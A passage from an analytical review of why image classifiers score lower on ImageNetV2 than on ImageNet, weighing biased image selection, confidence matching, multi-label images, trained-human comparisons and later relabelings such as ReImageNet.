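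This removes one piece of evidence against overfitting but doesn't show that overfitting occurred. A slope near 1 could result from overfitting that raised every network's score equally, which Recht and colleagues could not rule out, or from some other difference between the images that affects all networks alike. If the correction is accurate, the net effect of these causes is only about 3.6 points, so severe overfitting is plausible only if some other difference made the new images easier.

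### What the correction explains

The calculation has the same form as splitting the raw gap by confidence, but selection frequency doesn't depend on the classifier. Workers judged the images without seeing any network's output, so a network's failure to recognize a bus in an unusual color could not lower the bus's selection frequency. The result is therefore better evidence than the classifier's lower confidence is that the new images are harder.

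"Explained" has a limited meaning here. The correction predicts how accurate a network would be if ImageNetV2 had more clear images and fewer unclear ones, but it doesn't show why networks do worse on the unclear ones. Recht and colleagues suggested small objects, unusual poses and filters such as sepia as possible reasons. To the extent that these also make people less likely to select an image, reweighting by selection frequency counts their effect on accuracy as an effect of selection.

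A lower selection frequency doesn't mean that an image has a wrong label or that nobody could recognize it. Recht and colleagues had checked the labels of the new images by hand. An average difference of 4.5 points in selection frequency goes with an estimated difference of 8.1 points in accuracy. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the figures are consistent with networks being quite sensitive to differences that people notice only slightly.

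Selection frequency is also an imperfect predictor of a network's accuracy. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) compares the average selection frequency of each ImageNet class with a ResNet-50's accuracy on that class. Accuracy is generally higher in classes with higher selection frequencies, but there are exceptions.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the drop is evidence of. The 11.7-point figure probably greatly overstates how much accuracy classifiers would lose on another sample like the original. But it is still evidence that modest changes in how images are chosen can greatly reduce accuracy. Recht and colleagues suspected in 2019 that small variations in the human annotation process caused the drop. Engstrom and colleagues identified one such variation and estimated its effect.

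### The response from the ImageNetV2 researchers

In papers from 2020, members of the ImageNetV2 team continued to treat the drop as a real weakness of the networks. Taori and colleagues argue that because people had carefully reviewed the images for correct labels, an ideal robust classifier should have no substantial gap between the two sets. This holds for a classifier that recognizes every correctly labeled image, but one that makes mistakes will make more of them on less clear images even if all the labels are correct. The argument is therefore compatible with the evidence of biased selection.

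They also cite *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), which reports that five trained people had nearly the same accuracy on both sets, while networks lost 5 to 8 points even when any correct label counted. This suggests that the new images are not much harder for someone who knows the classes well. It is consistent with the finding that ordinary workers select them less often, since a trained person with plenty of time may recognize an object that a worker scanning 48 pictures misses.

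One of their results comes close to comparing the original and new images at equal difficulty for people. They separately examined the images that their labelers typically labeled in a minute or less, which were 756 of the 1,000 original images and 714 of the 1,000 new ones. The table shows how much accuracy three networks lost, counting a prediction as right if it matched any correct label.

| Network | Gap on all images (points) | Gap on quickly labeled images (points) |
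|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| AdvProp | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| FixRes | 5.9 | 3.9 |

Leaving out the slow images removes between a seventh and a third of the gap, far less than correcting for selection frequency does. The comparison is rough, because images within the one-minute cutoff can still differ greatly in clarity, and a slow answer may only mean that two dog breeds look alike. With so few images, the uncertainty is about 2 to 4 points either way. Still, among images that people labeled quickly, the networks made more errors on the new ones than on the original ones, which is some evidence that less clear images don't fully explain the drop.

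In a guest lecture, Ludwig Schmidt, who built ImageNetV2 with Recht and colleagues, still attributed about 11 points to distribution shift. In his slides, he marked the Mechanical Turk labelers' work and the sampling of images as the likely source of that shift. He and Engstrom and colleagues therefore largely agree on where the difference arose. A shift caused by flawed selection can still be a real difference between the test sets.

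Comparisons between networks depend less on how this dispute turns out. Taori and colleagues measure what they call effective robustness,

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)),$$

where $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the new set that is typical of ordinary networks with the same accuracy on the old one. If biased selection lowers the accuracy of all networks by similar amounts, it largely cancels out of this measure. One network trained with 300 million additional images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, when the trend predicted a loss of 8.6. Its advantage of 1.1 points doesn't require the full drop to be the networks' fault.

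### Later use of the result

*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) attributes the shift between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 to statistical biases in the image selection. It mentions this only as background, so it adds little evidence about the size of the effect.

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) instead attributes most of the drop to images with several correct labels. The two explanations may overlap, because a worker looking for one class could miss it in a picture full of other objects. We therefore can't add up the accuracy points attributed to each.

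The noise argument can also apply to the original images. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* points out that ImageNet's images had already passed one round of human selection, so a low reading in a new survey is more likely to be an underestimate than a sign of an unclear image. To see whether this affected their findings, the researchers repeated the relevant analyses with fewer workers, which should make any such bias larger.

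### Does the argument apply to matching on confidence?

Engstrom and colleagues write that the bias arises "whenever statistic matching is performed using noisy estimates". Whether this applies to the comparison by Anzaku and colleagues depends on what confidence is supposed to measure.

A network's confidence has almost no noise, because a trained network normally gives the same image the same confidence every time, whereas a second group of ten workers would give a different reading. The matched gap therefore needs no correction for noise if we only want to compare predictions to which one network gives equal confidence.

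The broader conclusion that the classifiers remain robust requires confidence to reflect something about the image, such as its difficulty. But confidence is a noisy measure of difficulty. Two networks of the same design can give the same image different confidences if they start training from different random values. By the noise argument, this noise makes the matched gap too large.

An invented example shows the direction. A network is right on 90% of clear images and 50% of unclear ones in both test sets. The old set is 80% clear and the new one 60%, so accuracy is 82% on the old set and 74% on the new. This raw gap of 8 points comes entirely from the new set's larger share of unclear images. In both sets, the network has high confidence on 80% of the clear images and 30% of the unclear ones. Within each kind of image, its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right.

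| Confidence | Clear images, old set | Clear images, new set | Accuracy, old set | Accuracy, new set | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 91% | 80% | 86.6% | 82.0% | 4.6 |
| Low | 53% | 30% | 71.3% | 62.0% | 9.3 |

At either level of confidence, more of the new images are unclear, because the new set has more unclear images overall. The accuracy gap is 6.5 points when we match every new image to an old one with the same confidence, but it would be zero if we could match on clarity itself. So a gap can remain after matching on confidence even when harder images account for the entire drop.

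This supports Anzaku and colleagues. Some of the 2.58 points that remain for their BEiT network may come from imperfect matching on difficulty rather than poorer performance on equally difficult images. Imperfect matching could also contribute to the slightly lower accuracy at a given confidence that calibration studies find on ImageNetV2. But a network that was worse at recognizing equally clear images in the new set could produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much to subtract for imperfect matching.

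The correction also doesn't address the earlier objection that whatever causes a network's errors can lower its confidence too. That problem can make the matched gap understate the lost ability, while noise makes the gap overstate the loss at equal difficulty, and we can't assume that the two errors cancel.

Researchers could reduce the noise by averaging the confidence of several separately trained networks, much as Engstrom and colleagues used more workers. If the matched gap kept shrinking as they added networks, noise would be a likely reason. But networks trained on the same images tend to share mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove. If all of them had low confidence on an unusually colored bus, the average would still make a clear picture look difficult. Matching on the 40 human readings avoids this problem, because the people who gave them had no part in the networks' training.

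## Do missing labels explain the drop, and do people show it too?

A network's top-1 accuracy can fall even if it recognizes objects as well as before, because more of the new images may show several objects while the benchmark accepts only one of them. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* attributes most of the drop on ImageNetV2 to this. The gap shrinks when any valid label counts as correct, but part of that reduction probably comes from annotators, who listed labels more generously for the new images than for the old ones. Shankar and colleagues used the same labeling procedure for both sets and found that networks lost accuracy on ImageNetV2 while trained people hardly did.

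### A second object in the picture

Shankar and colleagues reproduce an ImageNet photograph of a groom and a gown in front of a fence. Its label is "picket fence", so a network that answers "gown" is marked wrong even though the picture contains one. Volkov and colleagues explain that the label usually reflects the search query that found the image, which may not name the most prominent object. An image can also have several valid labels because classes overlap (an African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker") or because the picture is ambiguous, as with a shore that could belong to a lake or a sea.

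A second object can also lower confidence, because the softmax probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose a network gives "strawberry" a score of 10 and each of the other 999 classes a score of 0. Its confidence is 0.957. If the picture also contains an apple and "apple" also scores 10, confidence falls to 0.489, although the network has recognized both fruits. If the benchmark labels half of such pictures "strawberry" and half "apple", the network is right on about half of them, so its confidence is well calibrated.

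A test set with more pictures of this kind would therefore produce lower accuracy and lower confidence, but predictions of equal confidence would be about as accurate as on the original test set. ImageNetV2 shows roughly this pattern when predictions are matched by confidence. Missing labels are another possible reason for the networks' lower confidence, besides harder images and poor generalization. Comparing confidence on images with one valid label and images with several would test this directly, but the single-label paper does not do so.

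### Accepting any valid label

The study covers 315 published networks: the 100 most accurate on ImageNet and 215 chosen at random from a wide range of designs. For the original test set, the researchers used the ReaL labels, a 2020 relabeling in which people accepted or rejected classes that several networks had proposed. For ImageNetV2, they used labels from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024). They compared three metrics.

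| Metric | What it measures | Gap between the sets (points) | Networks with a gap below 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | Whether the top prediction is the benchmark's label | 6 to 14 | None |
| ReaL accuracy | Whether the top prediction is any valid label | 0 to 11 | 78 |
| Average subgroup multi-label accuracy (ASMA) | How many of the valid labels the network ranks at the top | 0 to 6 | 4 |

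In their July 2025 talk, Anzaku and colleagues gave the same ranges but counted 350 networks.

To compute ASMA, the researchers take a network's $k$ highest-scoring classes for an image with $k$ valid labels. If a picture shows a desk, a laptop and a mouse, they check the network's top three classes. They assume that a network trained with one label per image will still rank the other objects near the top.

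To test this assumption, they cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and placed two to nine of them on a black background, so that the surroundings could not serve as clues. Networks did fairly well. The best one scored 74.5%, and for some pictures with nine objects, its top nine classes were all correct. It also spread its probability over several of the objects, as the strawberry example suggests. So when a network's prediction matches a second object in a photograph, the network has often recognized that object. The experiment did not measure whether second objects are more common in ImageNetV2.

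### Were the two sets relabeled in the same way?

According to the labels used in the study, 16% of the original images and 48% of the ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label. But different people labeled the two sets of images, using different procedures.

For ReaL, networks proposed eight candidate labels per image. For ImageNetV2, Anzaku and colleagues used the top 20 predictions of a single network, EVA-02, as candidates to avoid missing valid labels. Two of 14 annotators checked each image. If they disagreed, or if neither chose the benchmark's label, one of five more experienced annotators reviewed the image and could remove or add labels. 6,425 of the 10,000 images went through this extra review.

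Annotators who see 20 suggested labels will probably accept more of them than annotators who see 8, even for the same picture. Estimates for the original test set vary with the labeling procedure.

| Source of the labels | Original images with several labels | ImageNetV2 images with several labels |
|---|---|---|
| ReaL | 16% | – |
| Anzaku and colleagues | – | 48% |
| Shankar and colleagues, samples of 1,000 images | 30.0% | 34.4% |
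| Volkov and colleagues | 33.3% | – |

Volkov and colleagues' estimate for the original set, 33.3%, is about twice ReaL's 16%, though the images are the same. They also showed their annotators 20 predictions per image and the objects that a detection program had found, so their estimate may be a fairer comparison for the 48%.

The mismatch directly affects accuracy because each additional label is another answer that counts as right. The published counts imply an average of at least 1.9 accepted labels per ImageNetV2 image, compared with 1.2 per original image. Labeling only the new set more generously would raise accuracy there and shrink the gap, even if the images in both sets contained the same number of objects.

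### Can the extra multi-label images account for the drop?

Shankar and colleagues provide the best available comparison, because the same people labeled both sets. Their estimates, as cited by Anzaku and colleagues, are 30.0% and 34.4%, a difference of 4.4 points. With 1,000 images from each set, the 95% interval for this difference is about 0.3 to 8.5 points.

A 4.4-point difference in the share of multi-label images can lower a network's accuracy by at most 4.4 points, and only if the network is right on every image with one label and wrong on every image with several. The average drop is nearly 12 points. If accuracy is 30 points lower on multi-label images, which is a large gap, the loss is only 1.3 points. With shares of 16% and 48%, the same 30-point gap lowers accuracy by nearly 10 points. The claim that multi-label images explain most of the drop therefore depends on comparing two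 relabelings that used different procedures.

The calculation accounts only for the share of multi-label images. Missing labels could lower accuracy more if the multi-label images in ImageNetV2 contain more objects each, or if their labels more often refer to an object in the background.

The single-label study also compared the two sets separately for images with the same number of labels. ReaL accuracy was broadly similar at each count, and slightly higher on ImageNetV2 for images with two or more labels. The networks were mostly worse on ImageNetV2 at ranking all the valid labels at the top, and the researchers acknowledge that some difference remains. They still conclude that networks on average "perform equally well or even better on ImageNetV2", which is hard to reconcile with ReaL gaps of up to 11 points. Matching images by label count is also an imperfect comparison, since many original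 images with one ReaL label would probably have gained a second under the ImageNetV2 procedure.

### What the subgroup metric measures

The smallest gaps, 0 to 6 points, come from ASMA, and the published formula for this metric has a problem. It goes through all 1,000 classes and counts each one as correct if the network and the annotators agree on whether it is present. For an image with $k$ valid labels, of which the network finds $h$, the score is

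$$1 - \frac{2(k-h)}{1000}.$$

A network that gets the only object in a picture wrong would still score 99.8%, because it correctly left out 998 absent classes. This would compress any gap to a fraction of a point. Yet the study reports gaps of up to 6 points and a best score of 74.5% on the composite pictures, where the formula can't produce anything below 98.2%. The researchers must have computed something else. They describe ASMA as an extension of a standard metric, example-based accuracy, which in this case would be

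$$\frac{h}{2k-h}.$$

This ignores absent classes and could produce scores like those reported. A network that finds one of two objects scores 33%, and one that finds neither scores zero. So the objection about absent classes applies to the printed formula but probably not to the results.

Even so, the ASMA gap doesn't measure how much of the top-1 drop remains. ASMA gives equal weight to the scores for each label count, so the 161 original images with five labels together count as much as the 39,394 with one. A difference in the share of multi-label images can't affect this average, so any remaining gap has another cause. Networks can also earn partial credit for an image under ASMA, so a point of ASMA isn't equivalent to a point of top-1 accuracy. The ReaL gap is easier to interpret, but it depends on how generously each set was labeled.

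### Five trained people

Shankar and colleagues spent more than a year on an experiment that avoids this problem. Three of them first reviewed all 182,597 distinct answers that 72 networks had given for 40,683 images from both sets, and marked each answer right or wrong. They counted an answer as right if it correctly named anything in the picture.

After a break of about six months, five of the researchers trained to choose among all 1,000 classes. They practiced on other images from the original set, but not on ImageNetV2, with separate drills for groups such as terriers, monkeys and insects. They also wrote a guide covering 431 classes. Each then labeled the same 2,000 images, 1,000 from each set in random order, over 28 days. They could consult the guide and 100 training images per class, and spent a median of 26 seconds per image. Afterwards they reviewed answers that only people had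 given, mixed with answers from networks, and could not see their own earlier choices.

The table gives accuracy against any correct label. The last column is the shift on the probit scale, which adjusts for starting accuracy.

| | Original test set | ImageNetV2 | Gap (points) | Probit shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 | 0.31 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 | 0.33 |
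| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 | 0.44 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 | −0.06 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 | 0.11 |

The best network, FixRes, lost 5.9 points of accuracy on the new images, while person D lost 0.9. We can't attribute this difference to one of them having started closer to 100%, because they had almost the same accuracy on the original images.

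The probit shifts suggest that missing labels don't cause most of the drop. In top-1 accuracy, the shift ranged from 0.31 for AlexNet to 0.36 for PNASNet. If missing labels were the main cause, the shift should be much smaller when any correct label is accepted, but for these three networks it is 0.31 to 0.44. That gap is smaller in percentage points than the top-1 gap, largely because the networks score higher on both sets. With only 1,000 images per set, each shift is uncertain by about 0.15 either way, so missing labels could still explain a modest part of the drop.

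It isn't clear which version of ImageNetV2 the 1,000 new images came from, since the first review covered all three. If the sample had been drawn equally from each, we would expect top-1 accuracy to fall by only about 4 points on average. The networks' accuracy fell by more than that even when any correct label was accepted, so most of the sample probably came from the standard version, MatchedFrequency.

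Each person's accuracy gap is uncertain by about two points, and averaging over the five people doesn't remove this uncertainty, because they all labeled the same images. People may therefore lose a point or two on ImageNetV2. All five also co-wrote the paper, and at least three had helped build ImageNetV2. Persons A, B and C had seen the test images and their labels during the first review. But D and E had not, and their gaps were similar, so familiarity with the images is unlikely to explain the results.

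### Are the new images harder for people?

If the new images were much harder for everyone, people should have lost accuracy too. Shankar and colleagues conclude that the shift "does not pose a challenge to humans" and that networks have a real robustness problem. Their experiment is good evidence that a careful observer can still recognize what the new images show, but weaker evidence that the two sets are equally easy.

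People and networks find different things difficult. All five people missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, while the 27 images that all 72 networks missed included 19 from object classes. On the 590 object classes, the five people scored between 96.7% and 99.8% on the new images, while FixRes fell from 95.0% on the old images to 89.1% on the new ones. The people's errors came largely from not knowing dog breeds and animal species, and the new set contains about as many images of these as the old one. Their accuracy could therefore stay the same even if objects in the new images are smaller or more often partly hidden, as long as a patient person can still make them out.

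Labeling times are weak evidence that the new images take more effort to label. The typical labeler needed more than a minute for 24.4% of the original images and 28.6% of the new ones, a difference of 4.2 points with a margin of error of about 3.9. This is consistent with the lower selection frequencies that Engstrom and colleagues measured for the new images.

Even if the new images are somewhat less clear, that probably doesn't explain the networks' whole drop, because a person about as accurate as the networks on the original images can stay that accurate on the new ones. But networks may not lose 5 to 8 points on a faithful replica of ImageNet, because Shankar and colleagues did not correct for the biased selection of the new images. Engstrom and colleagues estimated a corrected gap of 3.6 points, but for top-1 accuracy, so we can't combine the two results directly.

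### Relabeling in 2026

Two recent projects show how much corrected labels change scores on the original test set. In one of them, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues relabeled the 31,250 images in 625 of the classes, leaving out most of the hard-to-distinguish wildlife. The change in score ranged from a loss of 0.1 points for EVA-02 to a gain of 10.8 points for PaliGemma 2, a general-purpose model.

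Volkov and colleagues then extended the work to all 50,000 images, under the name ReImageNet. The table shows accuracy on the 48,114 images that contain at least one ImageNet class.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (general-purpose) | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
| GPT-5.4 (general-purpose) | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| SigLIP2-g (trained on captioned images) | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
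| EfficientNetV2 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

Networks trained on ImageNet labels gain the least. They have learned the benchmark's labeling patterns, including which of several objects the label tends to name and some of the labeling mistakes. EVA-02 is far more accurate than GPT-5.4 overall, but on single-label images whose original label was wrong, it answered correctly for 36%, compared with 46% for GPT-5.4. If ImageNetV2's labels follow slightly different patterns from ImageNet's, a network could lose top-1 accuracy while still recognizing the objects, even if both sets contain equally many multi-label images.

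Testing this would require relabeling both sets the same way, but ReImageNet relabels only the original. For ImageNetV2, Volkov and colleagues estimate a minimum number of label errors from images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agree. On the original set, 4.74% of these shared answers are wrong by the new labels. On ImageNetV2, 11.15% of the 6,801 shared answers differ from the benchmark's labels. The researchers attribute the excess to faulty labels, which gives at least 436 mislabeled images. This assumes that the models are equally reliable on both sets, which is the point in dispute. If they make more mistakes on the new images, some of the 436 labels counted as wrong are correct.

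Even careful relabeling involves judgment. Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to recheck difficult images for which GPT-4o's answer differed from their new labels. In about half the cases, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own.

### Wrong labels

A label can also name an object that isn't in the picture. Guo (2026, *Hard or Mislabeled?*) looked at the images that 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers all get wrong. He checked the original labels against ReImageNet and the ImageNetV2 labels against the 2024 relabeling. The last two rows are calculated from his figures.

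| | Original test set | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Images that all 66 classifiers miss | 1,892 (3.8%) | 726 (7.3%) |
| Share of these with a wrong label | 61% | 67% |
| Missed by all and wrongly labeled, as a share of the whole set | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| Missed by all and correctly labeled, as a share of the whole set | 1.5% | 2.4% |

All 66 classifiers get these images wrong, so the images add 3.5 points to each classifier's accuracy gap. About 2.5 of those points, roughly a fifth of the average drop, come from images with wrong labels. Wrong labels may therefore matter at least as much as the difference in the share of multi-label images, even though Recht and colleagues checked every ImageNetV2 image by hand.

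This estimate, too, relies on different relabelings for the two sets. Guo found that ReaL and ReImageNet agree for only 86% of images on whether the original label is right. Using ReaL for the original set lowers the 2.5 points only slightly, to about 2.2, but ImageNetV2 has no second full relabeling for the same check.

Wrong labels should also affect the confidence-matched comparison differently from missing ones. A picture with two objects tends to lower a network's confidence, so matching can account for some of the resulting errors. If a picture clearly shows one object but is mislabeled, the network may classify it correctly with high confidence and still be marked wrong. If the new set has more of these wrong labels than the original, an accuracy gap would remain between predictions of equal confidence. This could explain part of the 2.58 points that remained for BEiT after matching.
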